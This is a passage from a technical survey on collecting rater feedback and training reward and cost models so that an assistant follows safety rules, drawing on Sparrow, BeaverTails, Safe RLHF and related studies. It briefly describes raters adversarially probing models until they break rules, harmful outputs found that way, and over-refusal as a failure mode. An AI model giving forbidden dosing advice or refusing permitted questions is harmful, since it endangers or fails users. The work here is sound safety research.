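Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used a priority order to turn separate labels into training pairs. They asked four language models 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, repeating each question with six different sets of retrieved passages. Only three of the six sets contained the passage with the answer. An AI grader labelled each of the 2,400 responses on four criteria.

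If the passages contained the answer, the researchers compared two responses in this order:

1. Did the model attempt an answer?
2. Did the passages support it?
3. Was it correct?
4. Was it complete?

The first criterion on which two responses differed decided which one was preferred, and the researchers discarded comparisons with no difference. If the passages did not contain the answer, the researchers applied only one criterion, preferring a response that declined to answer over one that tried. Only 1,220 of the 3,600 possible comparisons produced a pair.

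Under the shorter order for missing evidence, two invented answers tie, so training never treats either one as preferred. The health company's order would still train the reward model to put A above B. The company could copy the legal design and discard every pair in which both responses give a dose. But discarding them leaves no record that both responses were forbidden, so a developer who wants a threshold has to keep the original labels.

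A priority order can also give too much weight to small differences. The legal grader had four levels for how well the passages supported an answer, and it put support before correctness, so a wrong answer with full support would beat a correct answer with one unsupported detail. This matters less for R1, which has only two levels, but it would matter if the company put a 1-to-5 safety score first.

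The labels were fairly stable. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs from other AI graders' labels, 91.7% of the pairs kept their direction and 1.2% reversed. However, no legal experts checked the labels.

The pairs were much less useful for training than this stability suggests. Ministral-8B, a small open model, picked the preferred response 59.3% of the time before training on them and 61.9% afterwards. The researchers traced this to length. A response that declines to answer is usually much shorter than one that tries, so length can obscure the intended preference. When they rewrote refusals and poor answers to match the length of good ones, accuracy rose to 81.8%. Adding general data about sticking to retrieved passages raised it to 84.9%. The health company could run into the same problem, because pairs like C and A often contain a short refusal and a long answer. The study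 tested only whether the model could choose between responses, not whether it would write better legal answers.

### Marking the part that went wrong

In RLHF with one overall reward, the model receives the reward after the last word. If A gets a low reward because of the dose, the model needs many other responses to learn that the dose was the problem rather than the friendly opening. Labels on spans (marked stretches of text) identify the problem directly.

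Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested the idea on two tasks with models that are small by current standards. The first was to make GPT-2 less toxic. An automatic toxicity detector scored the text after every sentence, and the reward for each sentence was how much it lowered the score. The average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.081. Scoring only the whole response reduced it to 0.130 and produced less fluent text.

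The other task was to answer questions in a paragraph, using supplied passages. Raters marked three kinds of error, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each:

| Error | Unit of text | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 69.6% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole response | 70.9% |

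They chose these units because raters seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended but agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence or clause contained one. The reward models for irrelevance and facts gave each unit +1 or −1. The reward model for missing information learned from pairs in which one response left out less than the other. The overall reward was a weighted sum of the three models' outputs.

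The same raters also compared pairs of responses overall. A reward model trained on these preferences predicted them correctly only 57.2% of the time. Both kinds of feedback took about six minutes per question, but the comparison task covered all six pairs among four responses, while the span task covered a single response. Marking errors therefore took a manageable amount of time, but not necessarily less time than comparison for the same amount of text.

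Wu and colleagues then trained one language model on each kind of feedback. People judged the span-trained model's answers more complete in 19.5% of 200 cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. It also made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant text. On overall quality, it won 61 cases and lost 49, a difference that could easily be chance. It also scored higher on automatic measures, with 81.6% of sentences free of detected factual errors against 78.1%, but those scores came from the reward models used to train it.

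The reward weights strongly affected the model's behaviour. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter, but the share of sentences without a detected factual error fell from 86% to 76%. Removing the relevance reward made answers about three-quarters longer, as the model copied text from the passages. Separate rewards therefore let a developer adjust one behaviour, but doing so usually makes another worse.

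Adding up rewards sentence by sentence can also hide a violation. Suppose A has ten sentences, one of which gives the dose, and D has five, none of which does. If every acceptable sentence scores +1 and the dose scores −1, A gets 8 and D gets 5. Training can still teach the model that replacing the dose with a harmless sentence gains 2 points, but it also teaches the model that longer answers score higher. For R1, the company would need a much larger penalty on the forbidden sentence or a threshold on the whole response. Sparrow's training averaged over many rules, which can similarly dilute a single violation.

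### Using marked spans to rewrite a response

Marked spans can also produce better comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had raters mark what they liked and disliked in long answers by Llama-3.1-8B and choose reasons from a list. The same model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, from the start of the answer to the end. Each rewrite formed a training pair with the version before it.

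For the health assistant, a rater would mark the dose in A, and the model would replace it with advice to call a pharmacist. The old and new versions would share the friendly opening and the explanation of the pill, so the preference could only be about the dose. When A is compared with C, a reward model has to separate the dose from differences in tone, length and completeness.

The researchers collected 1,303 disliked spans in 277 responses. They trained versions of Llama on different kinds of pairs and had four people compare their responses to 40 new prompts. The table gives Elo scores, which summarise wins and losses.

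| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo from human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 |
| Ordinary A/B choices | 277 | 1465 |
| Original and first rewrite | 277 | 1525 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Sample of single-step rewrites | 277 | 1620 |
| All single-step rewrites | 1,303 | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between all the single-step rewrites and the A/B choices means that the stronger model should win about 73% of the time. With only 263 human comparisons, the 95% interval for this gap runs from 4 to 247 points. An AI grader that made 2,898 comparisons found a wider and clearer gap. The differences among the last three rows are too small to show that single-step rewrites are better than one full rewrite. The benefit seems to come mostly from having a much improved version to learn from, whether the model reaches it in one step or several.

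Marking spans as well as choosing between two responses took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for the choice alone. The difference was small because the slow part was reading two long answers, which raters had to do in either case. Raters agreed moderately on which response was better (kappa 0.47), but they hardly ever marked exactly the same spans. CH-Wang and colleagues don't consider this a problem, since raters did not have to mark every fault and might well have accepted each other's marks. That reasoning works for preferences but not for a prohibition. If one rater marks the dose and another does not, the second has missed a violation, so the company would have to ask raters explicitly to mark every breach of R1.

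The method also depends on the model's ability to correct its own answer. A rewrite might replace "take two tablets" with "most people take two", which still gives a dose. Someone would have to check the rewrites against the rule before using them as improved answers in training. Direct Preference Optimization sometimes failed badly on pairs of answers that differed so little, and the researchers got better results with a related method designed for such pairs.

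### When does location matter?

Marking where a response breaks a rule is most useful when one sentence breaks it and the rest of the response is good. In A, for example, training should remove the sentence that gives the dose and keep the explanation of the pill. One overall label might teach the model to avoid the whole subject, as in C.

Raters can't mark where a warning is missing, because there is no text to mark. Wu and colleagues handled missing information by judging the whole answer and asking raters to mark the sentences in the source passages that it had left out. The health company has no such passages, but it could give raters a list of required warnings and ask which ones are absent. C's failure under R3 also applies to the whole response, since no single sentence in a polite refusal is wrong.

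Some violations are spread across several sentences. One sentence might say that a tablet contains 5 milligrams and another, three paragraphs later, that someone of the user's age needs 10. Each could pass alone, but together they give a dose. Small remarks can likewise add up to a lecture. Raters therefore have to read the whole response even when they label it one sentence at a time, and a reward model also needs the surrounding text as input.

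To decide whether to block a response, the company only needs to know whether it breaks R1 anywhere, and sentence labels can make that harder to judge. If a model wrongly flags 2% of harmless sentences and its errors are independent, it will flag about a third of harmless responses that are 20 sentences long. A single label for the whole response avoids this problem, and the company can still collect the location of each violation for training.

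## Asking raters about one rule at a time

In a per-rule judgement, a rater decides whether one response broke one rule. The health assistant's three rules and four responses therefore make twelve questions. A rater checking response A against R1 only has to notice the dose, and can ignore how friendly A is, how little help C gives and which rules take priority over others.

The developer has to decide which rules to ask about, collect labels on each of them and combine the labels into one reward.

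DeepMind's 2022 work on Sparrow is the fullest test of this format with human raters. Glaese and colleagues built Sparrow on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model far weaker than today's, and connected it to Google Search. The violation rates they measured are out of date, but their experiments on how people judge rules are less likely to be.

### Sparrow's rules and rating tasks

Eleven of Sparrow's 23 rules forbid stereotypes, harassment and pretending to be human. Seven cover misinformation and unqualified advice, and four cover basic helpfulness, such as staying on topic. The last is a general rule against statements "that could be considered harmful".

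Glaese and colleagues kept every rule short and wrote it so that a rater could understand it without reading the others. The medical rule, for example, forbids medical advice, requires the model to suggest seeing a doctor, and allows general questions about biology and medicine. Because it includes its own exception, it covers much of what the health company divides between R1 and R3.

The original model seldom produced harmful text unless a user provoked it, so ordinary conversations would have contained few violations to learn from. The researchers therefore showed each rater one rule and asked them to steer a conversation until the model broke it. The same rater then judged the result on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". For training, the researchers merged the two "break" answers, merged the two "follow" answers and discarded "unsure".

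This adversarial probing produced 14,576 conversations. Each label covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't identify the reply that broke the rule. The number of labels per rule ranged from 4,302 on claiming feelings or emotions to 284 on sexual aggression, partly because the researchers limited how much disturbing material they collected and let raters skip any rule that upset them.

Raters may misjudge whether their own probes made the model break a rule. In one published conversation, a user with a red, watering eye asks whether it could be an infection. Sparrow says it could, adds that it is only a computer program and tells the user to see a doctor for a diagnosis. The rater marked this as "probably break", but the researchers present it as an example of Sparrow avoiding a diagnosis. A company with a rule like R1 would need to tell raters in its instructions how to judge such cases.

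In a separate task, raters saw an unfinished conversation with several possible replies, most often four, and picked the best one overall, without having to consider any particular rule. Agreement was fairly low, with an alpha of 0.44.

### Specific rules against one general rule

Glaese and colleagues tested whether narrow rules work better than a broad one by collecting 1,078 conversations with the original model. Raters probed one specific rule in 538 of them and the general harm rule in the other 540, where the instructions listed the specific rules as examples. Other raters then judged every conversation against all the rules, with two independent ratings per rule. To avoid fatigue, no rater judged more than five rules on the same conversation.

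Raters who targeted a specific rule were more likely to get the model to break it than raters who probed for harm in general. The difference was notable for financial advice, which the general group seemed less likely to think of, even though it was on their list.

Raters also agreed more on narrow questions. The researchers merged the specific labels into one that recorded whether the conversation broke any specific harm rule. Alpha was 0.53 for this merged label (95% interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general rule (0.29 to 0.46). The comparison is slightly uneven, because the five-rule limit means that each merged label probably pooled several people's judgements, whereas each general label came from one person. Agreement varied across individual rules and was low for subtle ones, such as the rule against microaggressions (remarks that convey bias indirectly).

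The specific labels were also useful for training classifiers. Using the 538 conversations that targeted a specific rule, the researchers trained one classifier to predict whether a conversation broke a given rule and another to predict whether it broke any rule. To compare the two, they used the rule-by-rule classifier's highest violation probability across all rules. The table shows the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random violating conversation above a random compliant one.

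| Training data | Classifier that reads the rule | General classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier that was given the rule, when trained on half the data, still beat the general one trained on all of it. Some of the gap may come from their designs, since one generated the word Yes or No and the other used an extra output layer. The test set was also small, with about 160 conversations.

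The general rule still helped find gaps in the list. At least 19 of 566 general probes (the paper also gives their number as 540) contained a harm that no specific rule covered. These harms included advice on poisoning people, a failure to direct a suicidal user to a helpline and a false claim to know what someone's husband had searched for. The researchers checked only the 36 conversations that looked most likely to contain a new harm, so there may be more. A health company could ask raters whether a response might harm the user in a way that no rule mentions, and use their answers to write new rules.

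### What training changed

Training on preferences alone made people like the model's replies much more, but it also made the model break rules more often. Adding the rule classifier's scores to the reward lowered the violation rate, and so did adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts. Glaese and colleagues got the lowest rate by doing both.

The final model, which also picked the best of eight candidate replies, broke the targeted rule in 8% of probes. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the original model broke rules roughly three times as often. The 8% figure covers 18 of the 23 rules and excludes conversations that raters marked "unsure". It comes from conversations in which people were trying to cause a violation, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

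Training did not help with the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, legal advice and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest this was because search results often gave convincing support for a medical answer or a stereotype, and because they had collected less data on these rules. A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Medical advice had 1,168 labels, more than 16 of the other 22 rules. Financial advice had only 1,013, yet it isn't among the rules that training failed to improve.

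They also suspect that preference raters who had never done the rule task influenced the result. When such a rater unknowingly picks a rule-breaking response, the choice rewards the behaviour that the rule label penalises. People who compare responses should therefore learn the rules first, or compare only responses that follow them.

### How much one violation counts

Glaese and colleagues combined the rule scores in one way to choose among finished replies and in another way for training. To choose a reply, they used

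$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \sigma\big(r - \bar{r}\big)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

where $r$ is the reply's preference reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average preference reward, and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$. The second factor is the geometric mean of the $n$ probabilities.

When there are many rules, one violation lowers a geometric mean only slightly. If a reply certainly follows 22 rules and has a probability of only 0.01 of following a 23rd, the formula gives a score of $0.01^{1/23} = 0.82$, about 18% lower than if it certainly followed all 23. This example isn't from the paper, which doesn't state how many rules this step used. The drop would be 23% with the 18 rules from the probing tests and 78% with the health company's three.

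A response can easily make up for an 18% drop. If D has an average preference reward, its first factor is 0.5, so A needs a first factor of just over 0.61 to outscore it despite the violation. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's first factor is that high if a little over 61% of raters would prefer it to D.

Without the root, the violation would be decisive, because the product would fall to 0.01. But small doubts would add up, and a reply with a probability of 0.95 on each of 23 rules would get only 0.31. Taking the lowest single probability avoids both problems, and the researchers in effect did this when they compared classifiers. However, false alarms add up across rules, as they do across sentences. A classifier with an independent 1% false-alarm rate on each of 23 rules would wrongly flag about 21% of compliant replies.

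The 18% figure doesn't apply to training, where the researchers rescaled the rule scores by their running mean and standard deviation, then added a plain average of them to the preference reward. The formula in the paper's appendix rescales each rule's scores separately, which would make the penalty for a violation depend on how common that violation is.

For example, suppose the rule scores are always close to 0 or 1. If the model breaks a rule in 25% of replies, the standard deviation is 0.43, so a violation lowers that rule's rescaled score by about 2.3 and the average over 23 rules by 0.10. If it breaks a rule in 1% of replies, a violation lowers the average by 0.44. The rarer violation gets a larger penalty whether or not its rule is more important, and both penalties are small compared with a preference reward that has a standard deviation of 1.

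A developer can correct such weights, or change how to handle conflicts between rules, without collecting new labels. Glaese and colleagues consider this a key practical advantage of detailed rules.

### Do people agree about a single rule?

Recent studies suggest that agreement between raters depends heavily on the question they are asked. For *CompOrca* (2026), two annotators used a fixed codebook to decide only whether a response engaged with the request. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of raters judged whether a response was an instance of one named violation. For *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), two people checked records of AI agents' work for policy violations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed a public dataset in which physicians had marked whether a response met one medical criterion.

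| Study | Raw agreement | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|
| *CompOrca* | 96.7% of 150 responses | 0.93 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9% of 90 responses | 0.76 |
| Glaese and colleagues, any specific harm rule | – | 0.53 |
| *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* | 27 of 30 runs | 0.52 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 77.5% of 29,511 cases | about 0.36 |

The last kappa is a rough calculation from the share of "met" labels (77%), not a published figure. The question at the top of the table is close to asking whether C is a refusal, and people nearly always agree about that. Violations were rare in the 30 agent runs, which lowers kappa to only 0.52 even though the annotators disagreed just three times. With so few runs, that figure is also very uncertain.

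HealthBench comes closest to the health company's task, and its results are the least encouraging. In its data, 186 physicians gave 60,896 labels on 34 criteria, and they split on 22.5% of cases even though they judged one criterion at a time. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, so strict or lenient physicians were not the main cause. The choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in whether responses passed, but at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Most of the disagreement was specific to individual cases, so rewriting the criteria would probably remove only a little of it.

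Physicians disagreed more often when the user's question lacked context or was ambiguous (28.0% of cases) than when there was no uncertainty (13.2%) or when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself (13.4%). A rater judging R1 might similarly need to know whether the user had already quoted the dose on their own prescription. However, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the remaining variation may come from individual physicians being inconsistent.

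Agreement also falls when a text is close to the boundary of a rule. For *BabelSafe* (2026), raters saw one safety rule and judged whether a text violated it. Their individual labels matched the dataset's AI-generated labels 88.1% of the time for simple queries but only 72.6% for responses written to be borderline. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes a similar problem with medical answers that are broadly plausible but don't explicitly state a medication limit or an emergency threshold.

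*RubricsTree* (2026) also supports dividing a broad question into narrow ones. An automated grader that used yes-or-no health checks agreed with medical experts much more than one that used general principles (kappa 0.79 against 0.43). This doesn't show that people would agree more with each other, because the comparison was between a grader and experts.

### Why raters disagree

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement between raters: misreading the task, an ambiguous policy and different values. They studied 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They fitted a simple model to each person's labels to find which features of a conversation led that person to rate it "unsafe".

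Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the model's reply. Others rejected replies that changed the subject after a harmful remark, a move the policy neither clearly allowed nor forbade. When one reply suggested tea for a cough, college-educated raters labelled it unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less labelled it safe.

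Better training can correct a misread task, and a clearer policy can settle whether changing the subject is acceptable. The tea example may need a decision about values. A company enforcing its own policy can make that decision, but it has to write it down. Otherwise, a majority vote would leave the decision to whichever group had more raters.

Clearer wording doesn't always help. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting criteria made AI graders agree more with each other but changed their agreement with people by less than 0.01. Two graders misread a criterion that required a response *not* to ask follow-up questions, and passed a response that consisted entirely of such questions. Most prohibitions are worded negatively like this, and Sparrow's classifier had to judge whether the model "followed" a rule that began "Do not". For R1, it is probably safer to ask "Does the response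 give a personal dose?"

### What separate labels leave out

A yes-or-no label can hide a disagreement about whether a rule applies. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), three people judged 75 cases against regulations, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable". Their most common answer differed from the label drafted by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 18 cases. In 12 of these, the people thought the regulation did not apply, while the model had marked it as unmet. The same problem arises with R3 when a user asks only for a dose. A refusal then breaks no rule, because the question has no permitted part, but a rater who can only answer "yes" or "no" might still record a violation.

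Labels on separate rules also don't record how the rules interact. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation for images with text, includes rules that determine whether another rule applies, shift its threshold or override it. R1's priority over R3 is one such interaction, and the company has to supply it separately.

Some harms are visible only across many responses. A model that never states a stereotype could still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues found that training could make such biases worse. On bias-test questions whose right answer was "I don't know", the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias. The trained model gave that answer less often, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 65%. The health assistant might also give fuller explanations to some groups of users than to others without breaking R1, R2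 or R3 in any single response.

Labelling takes more work as the number of rules grows. At five rules per person, labelling one conversation on all 23 of Sparrow's rules takes five raters, and a second independent set of labels takes another five. Glaese and colleagues labelled conversations on every rule only for their experiment. Normally they had labels on one or a few rules per conversation, and a developer who uses such data should not treat a missing label as a "no". They also expected their classifier to need further changes to handle hundreds or thousands of rules.

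Asking about the whole policy at once is slow too. In *PAM* (2025), raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for compliance with a written policy and took about five minutes per item. At that speed, three ratings on each of 1,000 responses would take 250 hours. A single narrow question should be quicker to answer, but each additional rater still has to read the response.

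## Harm labels combined with rankings of harm

A list of broken rules doesn't show how bad a response is. Suppose response A gives the usual dose of the blood-pressure pill and another response gives ten times as much. Each breaks only R1, so they get the same label, although the overdose could kill the user. The number of broken rules doesn't show how bad a response is either. Response A breaks one rule, but it is worse than a response that breaks both R2 and R3 by lecturing the user and skipping part of the question.

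Raters can record differences in harm by comparing responses, but comparisons alone don't show whether a response is harmful. Researchers at Peking University have built datasets that use labels to separate harmful responses from harmless ones and rankings to order the responses within each group.

### Two judgements of the same response

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected answers to about 17,000 provocative questions, many of them from Anthropic's red-teaming data. Crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They judged the question and answer together, so an answer that defused a harmful question counted as safe.

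Crowdworkers then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They were instructed to ignore law and morality when ranking helpfulness, so a detailed recipe for methamphetamine counted as very helpful as well as extremely harmful. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer had to come above every unsafe one. Among safe answers, one that offered advice or facts ranked above a flat refusal.

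Raters who applied this scheme to the health assistant, with R1 as the only category of harm, might record the following:

| Judgement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Place for harmlessness | 3rd | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
| Place for helpfulness | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 3rd |

D ranks above C on both lists, so no way of weighing helpfulness against harmlessness would favour the over-refusal over the good answer.

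The larger version of the dataset has about 334,000 safety labels and 362,000 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed on 81.7% of the safety labels but only 62.4% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of the harmlessness comparisons. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.63 for the labels and between 0.2 and 0.25 for the comparisons.

Ji and colleagues added the category checks to fix problems with an earlier design. For the first two weeks, crowdworkers judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step, with no list of categories. They disagreed with the researchers so often about what counted as harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15% after the researchers split the task in two.

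### Are rankings better than rule labels?

Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in several ways. Three of the models used the same reward for helpfulness and a separate score for harm, and differed only in where the harm score came from. A fourth learned from one overall preference, for which raters weighed helpfulness and harmlessness together. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model to the original in their comparisons.

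| Source of the harm signal | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost learned from harm rankings and safe/unsafe labels | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Highest probability from 14 category classifiers | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| Average probability from 14 category classifiers | 69.4% | 59.1% |
| One mixed preference | 65.1% | 68.6% |

The cost learned from rankings did best on both measures. Averaging the classifiers, which the researchers liken to Sparrow's approach, did worse on harmlessness than even the mixed preference.

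Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of categories an answer falls into doesn't measure how harmful it is. An answer that certainly belongs to only one category gets an average of 1/14, or 0.07, even if it is extremely dangerous. A milder answer that belongs to three gets 0.21. The categories also overlap, so one insult can count as both hate speech and discrimination.

But averaging can't be the whole explanation. Taking the highest probability instead of the average, with the same labels, closed only 5.4 points of the 23.5-percentage-point gap in harmlessness between the average and the winning cost. In *Safe RLHF*, a companion project, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tried a cost based on a safety classifier's raw score. It too reduced harm much less than a cost that also learned from rankings.

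A likely reason is that a classifier trained only on labels learns how certain a violation is rather than how severe. It might score a plainly worded standard dose higher than a vaguely worded overdose. The experiments therefore count against measuring harm with labels alone, whether or not the developer averages them. They don't count against collecting labels, because the winning cost also used them.

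The results are also win rates against a weak model, so they don't show how often each trained model still breaks a rule. The health company mainly wants to know whether an answer contains a dose, and a label records that directly.

### How the cost model works

Dai and colleagues trained a cost model that gives each response a number, $C(x,y)$, which should be higher for more harmful responses. Write $y_h$ for the response in a pair that raters ranked as more harmful and $y_l$ for the less harmful one. Let $s$ be +1 for a response with a harmful label and −1 for one with a harmless label. The loss is

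$$L_{\text{cost}} = -\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_h) - C(x,y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_h\, C(x,y_h)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(x,y_l)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary comparison loss, which puts the costs in order. The other two push the cost of a harmful response above zero and the cost of a harmless one below it. In effect, they compare each response with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary, where the cost is zero. The "neither" option creates a similar zero point, but only from pairs that raters reject, whereas here every response has a label.

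Raters label both responses, A and B, harmful and rank B as worse. The table shows the loss for two sets of costs with the same gap.

| Costs | Ranking term | Label terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B 3, A 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 + 0.31 | 0.49 |
| B −1, A −3 | 0.13 | 1.31 + 3.05 | 4.49 |

The ranking term is the same in both rows, but the label terms are much lower in the first, where both costs are positive and so both responses are forbidden. If A and B had the same positive cost, the ranking term would rise to 0.69, so training would still push their costs apart.

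As in any Bradley-Terry model, the size of the gap between two responses' scores reflects how consistently raters agree, not how much worse one response is. The sign of a score can also be wrong. The cost model for the first round of training gave the correct sign to 95.6% of test responses, but the models for the next two rounds did so for only about 85%. All three models ranked roughly three-quarters of pairs correctly.

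### Maximising helpfulness under a limit

Ideally, training would make the model as helpful as possible while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le t$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the model's responses, $r$ is the reward for helpfulness, and $t$ is the limit. The researchers set $t$ to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two, which left a safety margin.

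To enforce the limit, the algorithm subtracts $\lambda C$ from the reward, raising the weight $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. The objective is still a weighted sum at any moment, but the developer chooses a limit on harm and the algorithm finds the weight. When the researchers tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, the extreme ones improved one quality at the expense of the other. Even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable one.

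After three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and people also found the model much more helpful than the original Alpaca-7B. Only part of this improvement is due to the cost model, because the researchers also gathered new data for each round and added red-teaming prompts from the second round on.

Separate questions also made the raters' job easier. They agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. In quality checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones.

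### What a limit on the average still allows

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still break the rule. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In the paper's example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second response is unsafe. Similarly, one extremely cautious refusal from the health assistant could offset two answers that each give a dose, leaving the model too strict with some users and dangerous to others.

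To fix this, they replace the cost in the penalty with $\max(C, 0)$. A harmless response then adds nothing to the penalty, however low its cost, so it can't compensate for a harmful one. The penalty weight never falls during training, though the researchers cap it. They compared the resulting model with the published Safe RLHF model, which also started from Alpaca-7B.

| Model | Average cost | Responses with a cost of 0 or less | Responses GPT-4 judged safe |
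|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Penalty on positive costs only | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

The Safe RLHF model's average cost was far below a limit of zero, but more than 9% of its responses had a positive cost. The true rate may be higher, because the cost model used for this test comes from the Safe RLHF project and also guided the training of the model with the new penalty. GPT-4 was much stricter, but it judged a largely different set of prompts, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable. The model with the new penalty did better in both columns. The penalty's weight is capped, though, so it still doesn't make R1 absolute.

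Later work has tightened the limit in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and proposes a method that guarantees this with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a variant that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text. All of these methods depend on the cost model being right, so if it gives A a negative cost, A passes under any of them.

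### Labels for severity

Raters can also label severity directly. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, expanded the list to 19 categories and had annotators, with help from GPT-4, assign each harmful answer one of three levels:

| Level | Short definition |
|---|---|
| Minor | Slight, legal harm that people can deal with themselves |
| Moderate | Noticeable harm to individuals, possibly death, that calls for professional or government help |
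| Severe | Harm to large groups that calls for a national or international response |

The dataset covers 265,000 question-answer pairs. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the same approach, with harm levels and two separate rankings, to models that work with images as well as text.

These levels are too coarse for the health company. An answer that leads one person to take a fatal overdose and an answer that puts one person in hospital for a night are both "moderate". The company would need its own levels, perhaps based on how far a dose exceeds the safe range. Under the annotation guidelines, annotators rank two answers even when both have the same level, because harm varies within a level.

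The guidelines also let annotators omit a category if its harm is much smaller than that of the others. This is sensible for describing the main danger, but a company that reports violations of each rule would have to forbid such omissions.

Severity is also harder to predict than safety. A classifier trained on the dataset distinguished safe from unsafe answers with 93% accuracy, but correctly labelled only 47% of minor cases and 64% of severe ones. A developer who blocked only the answers that the classifier labelled severe would let through more than a third of the truly severe ones.

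The dataset includes both single and separate preferences for the same answers, so Ji and colleagues trained three small Llama-based models on each type. The table shows how often each trained model beat the model it started from.

| Starting model | Helpfulness, single | Helpfulness, separate | Harmlessness, single | Harmlessness, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
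| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate preferences did better in every case, though the difference in harmlessness for Alpaca1 is negligible. The comparison doesn't isolate the feedback format, because the single preferences were used in ordinary RLHF and the separate ones in Safe RLHF, which has a cost model and an adjustable weight. The BeaverTails test of a mixed preference had the same weakness. The results also don't show whether severity levels improve training, since the cost model used only the safe/unsafe label.

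The researchers did find support for the cost model's zero point. When people graded the safety of individual answers, a cost of zero fell between the highest unsafe grade and the lowest safe grade. Zero can therefore serve as a rough safety threshold for single responses, at least for harms like those in the model's training data.

### Reward models that read the policy

Each of these cost models learns one fixed definition of harm. BeaverTails treats strong political opinions as unsafe, and none of its 14 categories covers giving a personal dose. Changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness doesn't alter that definition. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the two BeaverTails rankings to train models ranging from very helpful to very cautious, but they trained them all on the same judgements of harm. If the health company decided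 to let its assistant repeat the dose printed on a user's own prescription, it would need new labels and a new cost model.

In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) instead give the reward model the policy text along with the conversation. Sparrow's classifier also took its rule as input, but this model takes a whole policy, and much of its training uses altered policies.

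Some alterations change which rules apply. For a given conversation, an AI system writes a new rule that the response breaks and another that it doesn't. The researchers then add these rules to the policy or drop existing ones, and update the label to match. For example, a safe response becomes unsafe if an added rule forbids it.

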